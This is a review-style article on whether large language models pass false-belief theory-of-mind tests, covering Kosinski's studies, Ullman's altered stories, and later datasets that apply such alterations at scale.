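# Altered False-Belief Stories as Tests of Theory of Mind in Language Models

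## False-belief stories and the claim that language models pass them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists usually test it in children with a false-belief task, a short story or puppet scene followed by a question about what someone with a mistaken belief thinks or will do. Since early 2023, researchers have given such stories to large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next word, and the models have often answered correctly. But the models got many of the same stories wrong after small changes, such as making a container transparent or telling the protagonist the truth. Researchers still disagree about what these results show about the models and the tests.

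### Two stories

Most stories in this literature follow one of two designs. In the unexpected transfer task, someone moves an object while the protagonist is away. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983 and gave it to children aged three to nine. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts away his chocolate, and his mother moves it while he is out. When asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate, most three-year-olds say where it really is. Children begin to answer correctly at around four.

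The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), used a version with a cat. John, Mark and the cat are in a room with a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box, then goes to work. John comes home and walks into the room, not knowing what happened there while he was away. The question is where he will look for the cat.

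John last saw the cat in the basket. He did not see Mark move it, nobody told him, and he cannot see through the side of the box (an unstated assumption of the story). So he still believes the cat is in the basket and will look there, although the reader knows it is in the box.

In the unexpected contents task, a container holds something other than its label or appearance suggests. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer published it in 1987, using a tube of Smarties, a British sweet. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes how the experimenter shows a three-year-old the tube and asks what is in it, and the contents turn out to be something else. In Kosinski's version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but cannot see inside. She believes that the bag holds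 chocolate, because the label is her only evidence about the contents and labels are usually right.

Both answers depend on knowledge cues, meaning anything in the story that shows what the protagonist does or does not know. The cues here are John's absence, the opaque bag, and the fact that Sam has never seen the bag before. Changing one of these cues may change the right answer.

### Scoring a model

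A child answers by pointing or speaking. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so an experimenter can end the story on an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of the two candidate words. The experimenter can also let the model write its answer.

In a 2023 preprint, Kosinski tested GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022) on both the popcorn story and the cat story. He followed each story with three unfinished sentences and reset the model after each, so that no answer could influence the next. In the popcorn story, when one sentence had Sam open the bag and look in, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%, so it had the facts of the story right. When another sentence described what Sam believes, the model gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief might hint that the belief is wrong, so the third sentence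 avoided the word. It said that Sam is delighted to find the bag because she loves eating what is in it, and left the model to name the food. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. In the cat story, it gave the basket 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

He also fed the stories to the model one sentence at a time. In an extended cat story, the model's probability that John would look in the basket rose to 80% when he put the cat there and dropped to 10% when Mark moved it to the box while John watched. It rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved it while John was away. We would expect this pattern from a model that tracks what John knows, though it comes from only one story.

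A further check was to shuffle the words of each example story into 10,000 random orders. GPT-3.5 then gave the right pattern of three answers for 3% of the scrambled popcorn stories and 11% of the scrambled cat stories, compared with the $(1/2)^3 = 12.5\%$ expected from random guessing. Word counts alone therefore do not explain the correct answers. The check cannot rule out that the model recognised a familiar plot, because shuffling also destroys the plot.

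*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused Kosinski's stories, 20 of each type, and made every question multiple choice. This removes any doubt about how to interpret free answers, but makes lucky guesses easier.

### The first scores

The published Maxi and Smarties stories may have been in the models' training text. Kosinski therefore had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new stories, 20 of each type. Each story also had a reversed version with the two answers swapped. For instance, a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" became a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it answered all three questions correctly in both versions, which would happen about once in 64 attempts by random guessing between the two answers.

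Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved almost none of the tasks. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30%, and its January 2022 successor solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the 20 contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks, which Kosinski rounded to 93%. He compared this performance to that of a nine-year-old child. In a March 2023 revision, he lowered the GPT-3.5 figure to 90% and added the newly released GPT-4 at 95%.

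The comparisons with children deserve less weight than they received. Between February and March, Kosinski switched to a different source for the children's results. This lowered the equivalent age of the January 2022 model from seven to six, although its score stayed at 70%, and lowered that of GPT-3.5 from nine to seven. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told the journalist Cody Cottier, for *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* (2023), that the finding would be "a watershed moment" if it were true.

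### Why a false-belief story needs a true-belief control

The protagonist of a false-belief story is always wrong, a weakness psychologists knew about long before language models. Anyone who notices this can answer correctly by naming the place where the cat is not, without considering what John saw. This rule passes every false-belief item, and swapping the box and the basket does not expose it.

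A true-belief control does expose it. This is a matched story in which the protagonist knows the facts, so the correct answer is the real state of affairs. If John stays in the room and watches Mark move the cat, he will look for it in the box. The table compares four ways of answering on the original story, its control, and the reversed version of each, in which the cat ends up in the basket.

| How the answer comes about | John away, cat ends in box | John away, cat ends in basket | John watches, cat ends in box | John watches, cat ends in basket |
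|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "basket" | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| The place where the cat is not | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| The place where the cat is | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| The place where John last saw the cat | right | right | right | right |

Reversal can reveal a model's fixed preference for one word, but only the controls can reveal whether it assumes that the protagonist must be mistaken. Neither of Kosinski's versions from early 2023 included a set of controls. In his one-sentence-at-a-time test, John does see Mark move the cat at one point, but a single story cannot show how the model would have done on the other 39.

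### The stricter test

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, the version Kosinski published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, fixed this. Each of the 40 tasks now had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief controls, and the reversed versions of all four. Each scenario had two prompts, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task, and there were 640 prompts in total. A model that guessed between two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts, and one that assumed the protagonist is always wrong would solve none.

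| Version | What a model must answer to solve a task | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | False-belief story and its reversal | 93% | – | – |
| March 2023 | False-belief story and its reversal | 90% | – | 95% |
| 2024, controls left out | Corrected false-belief story and its reversal | 60% | 60% | – |
| 2024, full rule | All eight scenarios | 20% | 20% | 75% |

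Kosinski's supplementary figures suggest that the controls explain only part of davinci-003's fall from 90% to 20%, though he attributes the fall to them. He had also corrected the false-belief stories at the request of the journal's reviewers, and on the corrected stories davinci-003 scored only 60% even without counting the controls. The controls account for the remaining drop from 60% to 20%. The comparison for GPT-4 is even less exact, because the 95% score comes from the March 2023 model and the 75% score from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT.

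Still, 75% under this rule is a strong result. It matches the performance of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies, and the "always wrong" rule cannot produce it. Kosinski adds that a model that had only memorised similar stories would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls exclude simple heuristics but want tests of other explanations, such as associative learning. Kosinski also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two designs and suggests that a single ability, perhaps detecting false beliefs, underlies both. That inference is weak because, across eleven models ranging from tiny to very large, almost any skill that improves with size would correlate with these scores about as strongly.

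All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and are long out of date. The study's early figures were later corrected, but *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) still gives 93% for davinci-003, whereas the published paper gives 20%.

### Kosinski's dilemma

In 2023 Kosinski gave two possible explanations for a model passing false-belief tasks. The model may be able to attribute mental states, an ability that nobody built in and that emerged as a by-product of learning language. Or it may exploit regularities in the wording that reveal the answer without any reasoning about beliefs. But psychologists had used these tasks for decades without noticing such regularities, and if a model can use them, a child might too. So either models that pass have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it, in which case the conclusions that psychologists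 drew from them about people are also in doubt.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, read Kosinski as taking the first option. Kosinski does lean that way in the preprint, but urges caution. By 2024 he had softened his position. He granted that models probably reach some correct answers by recalling similar stories and using unknown language patterns, argued that they may reach others by tracking mental states, and left readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind.

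The dilemma arises only if models really do pass. Ullman challenges that premise with eight hand-written variations, and he also argues that the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true.

### Two kinds of alteration

An alteration, or perturbation, is a small, deliberate change to a test story. Two kinds matter here, and they test different things.

An answer-changing alteration reverses the correct answer by letting the protagonist know the truth. Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label no longer misleads her. The correct answer is now "popcorn" instead of "chocolate". Logically, the altered story is a true-belief control. A model that has learned how such stories usually go, and doesn't use the information about what Sam can see, will still answer "chocolate".

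An answer-preserving alteration changes the story but not the correct answer, for example by adding an irrelevant detail. Ullman found an extreme case by accident. A stray double space in his transparent-bag story, just before Sam finds the bag, changed GPT-3.5's most likely completion of the sentence about what she loves eating from "popcorn" to "chocolate". Such errors show that the model's output depends on features of the text unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Success is less informative, because the protagonist of an ordinary false-belief story is still wrong after an irrelevant detail is added, so a model can still answer correctly by following the rule "name the place where the object is not".

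Researchers call a model brittle when it passes a standard item but fails a slightly altered one. Whether brittleness counts against theory of mind depends on the distinction between competence, having an ability, and performance, showing it on a given test. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues regard genuine theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. A language model might pass a test without having such a causal model. It might also fail despite having one because of task demands, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

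Kosinski's example of such a demand is an intelligence-test item that underprivileged children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. He similarly suspects that davinci-003 may fail a story with a transparent container because it does not understand transparency. If so, the error is weak evidence of how the model handles beliefs. Children between four and six also make mistakes on true-belief stories, even though many of them already pass the false-belief version.

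## Eight hand-written changes to two stories

Ullman posted his reply on 16 February 2023, in the same month as Kosinski's preprint. He started with Kosinski's popcorn and cat stories and used the same unfinished sentences and the same model, text-davinci-003, which had the best scores at the time. He expected weaker models to fail if that one did. He then rewrote each story by hand in four ways.

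He meant every change to be simple enough for a child, and to leave the character with a true belief or at least without the false one. In one version each of the popcorn story, Sam can see through the bag, cannot read the label, hears the truth from a friend, or packed the bag herself. In three versions of the cat story, John can see the cat through the side of its container, sees it on top, or learns of the move by phone. The last change gives John no new information and asks about Mark, who moved the cat.

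Two of Kosinski's three unfinished sentences followed each story. The direct prompt mentions the belief ("She believes that the bag is full of" or "John thinks that the cat is in the"), and the indirect prompt is about what Sam loves eating or where John will look. The table gives the probability of the wrong word after each prompt.

| Change | Altered words | Correct answer | Wrong answer, direct prompt | Wrong answer, indirect prompt |
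|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside" | popcorn | chocolate 95% | chocolate at most 42% (popcorn 58%) |
| Sam cannot read | "Sam cannot read. Sam looks at the label." | not chocolate | chocolate 98% | chocolate 78% |
| A friend tells Sam | A friend says that the bag holds popcorn and that Sam should "ignore the label"; Sam believes this | popcorn | chocolate 97% | chocolate 81% |
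| Sam packed the bag | "Sam fills a bag with popcorn and closes it"; she also writes the label | popcorn | chocolate 87% | chocolate 63% |
| Transparent containers | "a transparent plastic box, and a glass chest" | box | chest 94% | chest 90% |
| "On" instead of "in" | Cat "on" the basket, then "on" the box; "John looks around the room" | box | basket 97% | basket 74% |
| Phone call | Mark phones to say he will move the cat to the box; "John believes him" | box | basket 97% | basket 94% |
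| Question about Mark | "John and Mark come back and enter the room"; both prompts name Mark | box | basket 99% | basket 54% |

The right answers in the unaltered stories were "chocolate" and "basket", and the model mostly kept giving them after the changes had made them wrong. It gave the wrong word a higher probability than the right one in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The model failed all eight stories under Kosinski's rule, which required getting both prompts right.

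### The transparent bag in full

In his main edits to this story, Ullman added the sentence about transparent plastic and removed "She cannot see what is inside the bag." The bag still holds popcorn and has a "chocolate" label, and Sam, who has never seen it before, still finds it and reads the label.

"Popcorn" is the obvious answer to most readers, but it takes several steps to reach, and the story leaves most of them unstated:

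1. Transparent plastic lets anyone who looks at the bag see its contents. The added sentence has "you can see", which does not mention Sam.
2. Sam reads the label, so she must be looking at the bag, and the popcorn is in view.
3. She recognises what she sees as popcorn.
4. The label contradicts what she sees, and she trusts her eyes.
5. She therefore believes that the bag is full of popcorn.
6. For the indirect prompt, there is one more step. She is delighted with a bag that she believes to hold popcorn, so popcorn is presumably what she loves eating.

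Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, treat the first three steps as separate places where a model might go wrong. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, object that a wrong answer here may reflect missing knowledge about transparent bags (the first step) or a different guess about whether Sam trusts the label or her eyes (the fourth), so the story may not test theory of mind directly.

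Ma and colleagues also require a valid test to make the answerer distinguish their own view from someone else's. The transparent bag does not do this, because Sam's belief matches the facts. But that is true of every true-belief control, so this requirement would rule those out too. Their point about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Step 1 depends on knowledge of plastic, and a model could fail there while handling beliefs well. Steps 2 and 3 concern what a person learns by looking, which is much closer to what the test is meant to measure.

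The answer to this story is almost settled. Someone who sees popcorn through clear plastic will normally believe it is popcorn. But the only thing Sam does with the bag is read its label, and a reader who expects stories to mention what matters may conclude that she believes the label. Pi and colleagues note that people also did relatively poorly on the transparent version when another group tested them.

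GPT-3.5 gave incompatible answers to the two prompts. After the direct prompt, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. After the indirect prompt, "popcorn" was the most likely answer, at 58%. Both prompts depend on the same belief, so a model that worked out what Sam believes and used the result should have named the same food both times. One possible reason is that the word "believes" hints at a mistaken belief, as Kosinski suspected. That hint would have helped the model in the original story but pushed it towards the wrong answer in this one. The result fits this explanation, but one story cannot confirm it.

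It's also unclear whether the plastic contributed to the 58%. When Kosinski fed the original popcorn story to the model sentence by sentence, "chocolate" and "popcorn" were about equally likely on the indirect prompt until the sentence in which Sam cannot see inside, which raised "chocolate" to about 80%. Ullman deleted this sentence, so the deletion alone may have moved the model towards "popcorn". He does not report a version with the sentence removed and no mention of plastic, which would have shown how large this effect was.

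### The double space

An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on the indirect prompt too, with "chocolate" at 50% and "popcorn" at 38%. The text he gave the model contained the stray double space described above. Without it, "popcorn" rose to 58% and became the more likely word. The final version of the paper, dated 14 March 2023, includes the correction.

The correction removes one of sixteen apparent failures. An extra space that most people would not notice shifted "popcorn" by 20 percentage points, which is evidence that the model is brittle. It is also a reason to distrust any result with a narrow margin, including those that count against the model. The closest remaining failure is on the indirect prompt about Mark, where the basket leads the box by 54% to 43%. A typing slip could plausibly reverse that. The results on the direct prompts are less vulnerable to such small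 changes, because the wrong word has at least 87% on all eight and the right word never has more than 10%.

### Three other ways around the label

When Sam cannot read, the label gives her no information. She cannot see into the bag either, and nobody has told her what is in it, so she has no reason to believe it holds either chocolate or popcorn. Ullman allows for this when he introduces the changes, requiring only that Sam not come to believe the bag holds chocolate. The change removes her false belief without giving her a true one, so it is not an answer-changing alteration in the usual sense.

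The prompts suit this story badly. "She believes that the bag is full of" presupposes that Sam has a belief about the contents, and the indirect prompt says she is delighted with a bag she knows nothing about. The story mentions only two foods, so a program that has to continue the sentence will probably choose one of them. Giving "chocolate" a probability of 98% is still a mistake, because Sam cannot read the "chocolate" label. But no single word would have been right, so the story is a poor item for scoring.

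The friend's testimony makes a much better test because answering correctly doesn't require knowing anything about plastic. Before Sam enters the room, a friend warns her not to go by the label because the bag really holds popcorn, and Sam believes this. The only way to defend the answer "chocolate" is to suppose that Sam forgot the warning or changed her mind when she read the label. Ullman considers this possibility but prefers the simpler explanation that the model's reasoning is sensitive to small, irrelevant changes.

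His figures suggest something slightly different. On the indirect prompt, "popcorn" had 14% in the original story and 13% after the friend's warning. On the direct prompt it went from 0% to 2%. The warning is the most relevant sentence in the story, and it made almost no difference. The double space is a case of a model reacting to something irrelevant. The friend's testimony is a case of a model ignoring something relevant, and that is the more damaging failure for a claim about beliefs. (The comparison is slightly rough, because Ullman also changed a few other words.)

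In the last popcorn story, Sam fills the bag, closes it, writes the label and then reads it. "Chocolate" would be right only if she had suddenly forgotten what she put in the bag, yet the model gave it 87% on the direct prompt. It gave "chocolate" 63% on the indirect prompt, but that result means little because the prompt doesn't fit the story, since Sam is "delighted to have found" a bag that she packed herself and never lost.

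Ullman uses this story to illustrate a pattern he noticed across several variations, not all of which he describes. Having Sam read the label at the end of the story strongly affected the model's answer. Perhaps the model gave too much weight to whatever came last. Testing that would require pairs of stories that differ only in when Sam reads the label, and the paper contains none.

### The cat story and the sentence that Ullman left in

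Kosinski's cat story ends with a sentence about John: "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." In the original, this sentence confirms that John's belief is out of date. Ullman kept it in all four of his versions, changing "he" to "they" in the last. In the first three, it conflicts with the change he made to the story.

The conflict is worst with the glass chest and the transparent plastic box. John puts the cat in the chest, Mark moves it to the box, and John comes back and enters the room, where the cat is now in plain view. But the story never mentions John looking. He left home believing that the cat was in the chest, and he will keep believing it until he sees otherwise. Because the prompt "John thinks that the cat is in the" doesn't specify a time, someone who pictures John at the door, before he has looked around, can reasonably answer "chest".

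The indirect prompt adds to the doubt, because people do not usually look for a cat they can see. Taken literally, the leftover sentence does not settle whether John sees the cat, since he could see it in the box and still not know how it got there. But in the original story the sentence served only to show that John was mistaken, and a reader may well take it the same way here.

Ullman partly deals with this problem. He reports that the errors persisted when he added that John carefully looks around the room, and when he went back to opaque containers but had the cat's tail sticking out of the box, again with John looking around carefully. These are better tests than the version he printed because they make it clear that John looks, but he gives neither their full wording nor their probabilities.

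In the version with "on", the cat sits on the basket and later on the box. The printed story includes "John looks around the room", so he should almost certainly look for the cat on the box, although the next sentence is about what he doesn't know. The model gave the basket a 97% probability on the direct prompt. Ullman says the failure may lie in theory of mind, in understanding the scene, in relations such as "on" and "in", or in several of these at once. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer models on rewritten versions of Ullman's changes. The transparent containers and the "on" story were the only two that almost all of the models still failed.

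In the phone call version, the leftover sentence nearly contradicts the rest of the story. Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him, so John does know roughly what happened while he was away. Even if he knows only of the plan, he believes it will go ahead, so he should expect to find the cat in the box. The model's basket probabilities, 97% and 94%, were almost the same as in the original story, much as with the friend's warning. Ullman found similar mistakes when John phoned to ask Mark to move the cat and Mark agreed.

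The question about Mark is the clearest of the four, because the containers stay the same and nobody receives any new information. Mark put the cat in the box before he left for work. He may not know what happened in the room after that, but the box is the last place he saw the cat, so he should look there. On the direct prompt, the model assigned a 99% probability to the basket.

Ullman designed this question to detect whether a model had learned from many similar stories that people look for things in the wrong place. Such a model would answer that both men will look in the basket. A model that confused Mark with John, the usual subject of the question, would give the same answer, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

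The indirect prompts suggest that the changed facts had some effect on the model, even though its direct answers were almost all "basket". In the original cat story, the basket had 98% on both prompts. On the indirect prompt, it fell to 74% in the "on" story and to 54% for Mark, and nearly all of the difference went to the box.

A strict reader might exclude the unreadable label and the printed glass-chest story as unclear, and the transparent bag and the "on" story because they depend on understanding objects. That would leave four stories: the friend's warning, the bag that Sam packed, the phone call and the question about Mark. On the direct prompt, the model gave the wrong answer in all four, with probabilities of 97%, 87%, 97% and 99%.

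### What a handful of failures can establish

These four are enough to show that GPT-3.5's high scores on the standard stories do not establish a general ability to work out what people believe from what they have seen, done and heard. A model with that ability should have handled the version in which a friend tells Sam the truth, and GPT-3.5 did not. Ullman also argues that such failures should outweigh a good average score, as they would for a machine that knew its times tables but could not multiply large numbers.

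Each of the eight stories is still a valid counterexample, but together they cannot provide a failure rate, because they are not a random sample of such alterations. Ullman wrote them himself, four from each of two originals, and he says that he does not list every case he tried. He doesn't report how many he tried or how many the model got right. If the model failed only one alteration in ten, someone who tried about eighty would still find about eight failures. If the eight had been a random sample, eight failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that the model fails at least 69% of all such alterations, because $0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$.

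They also don't show why the model failed. For the altered stories, Ullman reports only the prompts about beliefs, not Kosinski's check on the facts, so it is unclear whether the model had lost track of the cat or knew where it was and drew the wrong conclusion about John. He also doesn't report reversed versions, such as a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn", which would show whether the model was following the label or simply favoured the word "chocolate". And he has no matched stories with an equally long but irrelevant addition, which would show how much of the trouble comes from extra text.

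Ullman's paper has no human participants. He cites research on how young children understand what others can see and how sensitive they are to whether a speaker is trustworthy, which makes it plausible that young children could manage his stories. But that research used other materials, and he calls the changes "trivial" in his title based on his own judgement of how easy they are.

These results concern one model from November 2022, and Ullman expected its successors to do better. He compared testing any particular system to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a leaking basin. He suggested that others could produce more stories by varying what characters can see and whom they trust, and by asking about everyone present. But he chose not to supply a benchmark or a program that generates variations, because he was concerned that a model could train on such material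 and learn to pass the tests without learning to reason about beliefs. In a footnote, he apologised that his own paper had probably made things harder for future researchers in the same way.

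## Datasets that apply the same changes to many stories

Ullman's eight hand-picked stories could not establish a failure rate or allow a fair comparison between kinds of change. Two groups of researchers have since applied his changes to larger sets of stories, so that each kind of change appears in several plots.

### From eight stories to 183 items

Shapira, Levy and colleagues were the first to apply the same changes to many stories, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), an early version of which they posted in May 2023. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 false-belief stories, based on Ullman's changes. In the contents stories, they made the container transparent, made the label useless to the protagonist, had someone trustworthy tell the protagonist the truth, or had the protagonist fill or label the container. In the transfer stories, they made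 the containers transparent, replaced "in" with "on", had someone trustworthy tell the protagonist the truth, or asked about the other person. One author wrote each item and another checked it. The dataset has 110 contents items and 73 transfer items.

They also added true-belief controls, but only to the contents stories, by correcting the label. A bottle of beer is now labeled "beer", so a protagonist who reads the label is right about the contents. These controls don't catch a model that simply repeats the label, because people usually believe a label they read, whether or not it is true. In this dataset, only the altered stories can catch such a model, such as those in which the protagonist can see the contents or hears about them from a friend.

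As in Ullman's paper, the unreadable label is poorly suited to a choice between two foods. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless group it with the transparent bag, as a case in which the protagonist should know the truth.

The researchers tested 15 models: four from OpenAI, six of Google's Flan models and five of AI21's Jurassic-2 models. GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) did best, with 79% of questions right, ahead of its predecessor davinci-002 at 76% and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 75%. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 32%. Scores were lower when counted by story instead of by question. Davinci-003 fell to 61% and GPT-4 to 57%, while Google's Flan-UL2 fell from 65% to 23%, just below the 25% from always giving the most frequent answer.

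The model davinci-003 scored 79% here after failing all eight of Ullman's stories. But the 79% combines results from the altered stories, the originals and the controls, and includes questions about what is really in the container as well as questions about beliefs, so it doesn't measure success on the alterations alone. Shapira and colleagues report that accuracy fell on the altered stories, and conclude that the models have some theory-of-mind abilities but no robust ones.

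### The Clever Hans comparison

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who tensed and relaxed slightly as Hans reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that models pass false-belief tests in a similar way, by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. They suggest that models may use shallow rules, familiarity with particular test stories from the training text, or both. Altering a story removes the usual link between the cue and the answer, much as Pfungst's screen did.

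The comparison with Hans is only partly apt. Pfungst identified the movements Hans was responding to and could make him tap by reproducing them. But a drop in accuracy on altered stories shows only that a model depends on something other than the characters' knowledge, without identifying what it is. Hans also could not do arithmetic at all, whereas a model might combine shortcuts with some real ability to track beliefs.

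A second experiment in the paper has the same limitation. Shapira and colleagues left out or repeated information in 30 stories from ToMi, an older collection of transfer stories that a program wrote from templates. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories but 20% on these. Part of the gap comes from second-order questions, which ask where one character thinks another will look. Kosinski's stories do not include them. Without these questions, GPT-4 scored 52% on the adjusted ToMi stories. The researchers take the lower scores as a sign that the new stories leave less room for shortcuts. That may be right, but the stories are also terse lists of people entering and leaving rooms, so a model could lose track of the events even if it had no particular trouble with beliefs.

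### Ten classes of alteration

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues wrote seven new base stories for *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, a preprint from February 2026, instead of reusing Kosinski's. Four are of the contents type and three are of the transfer type. The researchers altered each story by hand in up to ten ways. Some changes don't fit every story (making a label unreadable only works in a story that has one), so the dataset has 61 altered stories, or 68 with the base stories.

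Five of the ten classes come from Ullman: transparent containers, changed prepositions, unreadable labels, containers that the protagonist filled or labelled, and questions about someone other than the protagonist. The other five are new. None of the ten includes the friend's warning or the phone call from Ullman's stories, although these were among his clearest tests. One of the new classes instead has a known liar offer information.

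The class called "conclusion from sentiment" needs the longest chain of inference. In the example, Esther finds an opaque gift box with a card from her parents, who write that they are sure she will like the present. She shakes the box and hears small pieces, which could be chocolate truffles or licorice. She once told her parents that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. The box contains licorice, and she does not open it. The expected answer is that she believes it contains truffles. To reach that answer, a reader has to assume that her parents remember what she said, that Esther assumes they do, and that she concludes the box contains truffles. The story does not mention her drawing this conclusion, and a cautious reader might say that she doesn't know.

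Following Kosinski's stricter design, a program fills in templates to make 16 questions for each of the 68 stories, for a total of 1,088. The questions cover the true situation, a protagonist who knows the facts, a protagonist who finds the container open, and the story's own protagonist. Judging from the published percentages, only two of each story's 16 questions, or 136 in total, are about the belief the story was written to test. The main results concern these 136 questions, which the researchers call the false-belief questions even when an alteration makes the protagonist's belief true.

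Nickel and colleagues also annotated each story sentence by sentence with what the protagonist believes at that point. In one unaltered story, Esther finds an opaque paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables". Her belief about the contents is "unknown" for four sentences and becomes "vegetables" in the fifth, when she reads the label. Where a sentence allows more than one reading, the annotation lists all the acceptable beliefs. Because a belief can be "unknown", the scheme can also describe a protagonist who cannot read, which a choice between two foods cannot.

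### Accuracy by class

The researchers tested six open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, Vicuna-33B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and DBRX. Each model gave only an answer under direct prompting, but under step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting it first wrote down the protagonist's belief after every sentence of the story. The table gives the six models' average accuracy on the false-belief questions, with paraphrased examples.

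| Class | Example | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | Esther reads a false label on an opaque bag | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Non-protagonist belief | The question is about what Carl believes | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated information | Truffles and museum pieces stand beside the bottle | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red without Charlie knowing | 55.7% | 43.6% |
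| Induction from baseline | The bag has always held sweets before | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Late label | Charlie himself put mangos in the box labelled "bananas" | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Transparent container | Esther can see that the bag holds sweets | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Conclusion from sentiment | Esther's parents know what she likes | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
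| Uninformative label | Charlie cannot read the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Preposition replacement | The mangos are on the box | 32.9% | 24.2% |

The effect of an alteration depends on its kind. Adding unrelated information or asking about another person made almost no difference to direct answers, although davinci-003 had failed Ullman's version of the second change. Scores on the five hardest classes of alteration were all below 40%.

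Nickel and colleagues emphasize spatial reasoning, meaning transparent containers and prepositions, but the unreadable label, the lying sister and the parents' gift were about as hard, and none involves unusual spatial relations. The transparent-bag example also includes an explicit statement that Esther can see the sweets, which weakens the idea that models fail only because they don't know what transparency implies. Later studies examine that failure by editing the story one step at a time.

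A model that had merely learned that protagonists are always wrong could make Mixtral's errors on transparent containers, but not its errors on stories like the gift story. In the gift story, such a model would name whatever is not in the box, which is truffles, the expected answer. Yet Mixtral answered only 2 of 14 questions in this class correctly, compared with 13 of 14 about unaltered stories.

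The six models did much better on the other 14 questions about each story, which concern the facts and well-informed protagonists, than on the false-belief questions. On all 16 questions together, they averaged about 85% on unaltered stories and 79% over the whole dataset. On the false-belief questions alone, they averaged 67% and 50%.

The choice of questions also changes which class looks hardest. Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, ran four models on the same 68 stories, scored all 1,088 questions, and found that automatic change was the hardest class. It also scores lowest in the 2026 results, at about 66%, when all 16 questions are averaged, but it is one of the easier classes on the false-belief questions alone. A plausible reason for the low average is that when mangos ripen unobserved, for example, even a question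 about the facts requires the model to work out what has changed.

The 2026 paper presents the dataset as new, but the stories and belief annotations were already part of the 2024 study. Because both depend on the same seven base stories, the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### Which models got worse

With direct prompting, Nickel and colleagues' table does not show the steep drop under alteration that they report for all six models. The "all stories" columns below include the unaltered stories, and the last two columns show in how many of the ten altered classes a model's direct answers reached a given accuracy.

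| Model | Unaltered, direct | All stories, direct | Unaltered, step by step | All stories, step by step | Classes above 50% | Classes at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 61.5% | 46.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% | 5 | 6 |
| Vicuna-33B | 27.3% | 42.7% | 81.8% | 49.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 92.9% | 47.4% | 78.6% | 50.4% | 3 | 6 |
| Yi-34B | 42.9% | 46.5% | 100% | 48.8% | 4 | 4 |
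| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 69.9% | 4 | 6 |
| DBRX | 78.6% | 53.7% | 100% | 57.5% | 5 | 5 |

When the models answered directly, Vicuna and Yi did slightly better on the whole dataset than on the unaltered stories. Llama-2 did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Only Mixtral, Llama-3 and DBRX dropped beyond the 95% confidence intervals. With step-by-step prompting, all six models did clearly worse on the whole dataset than on the unaltered stories.

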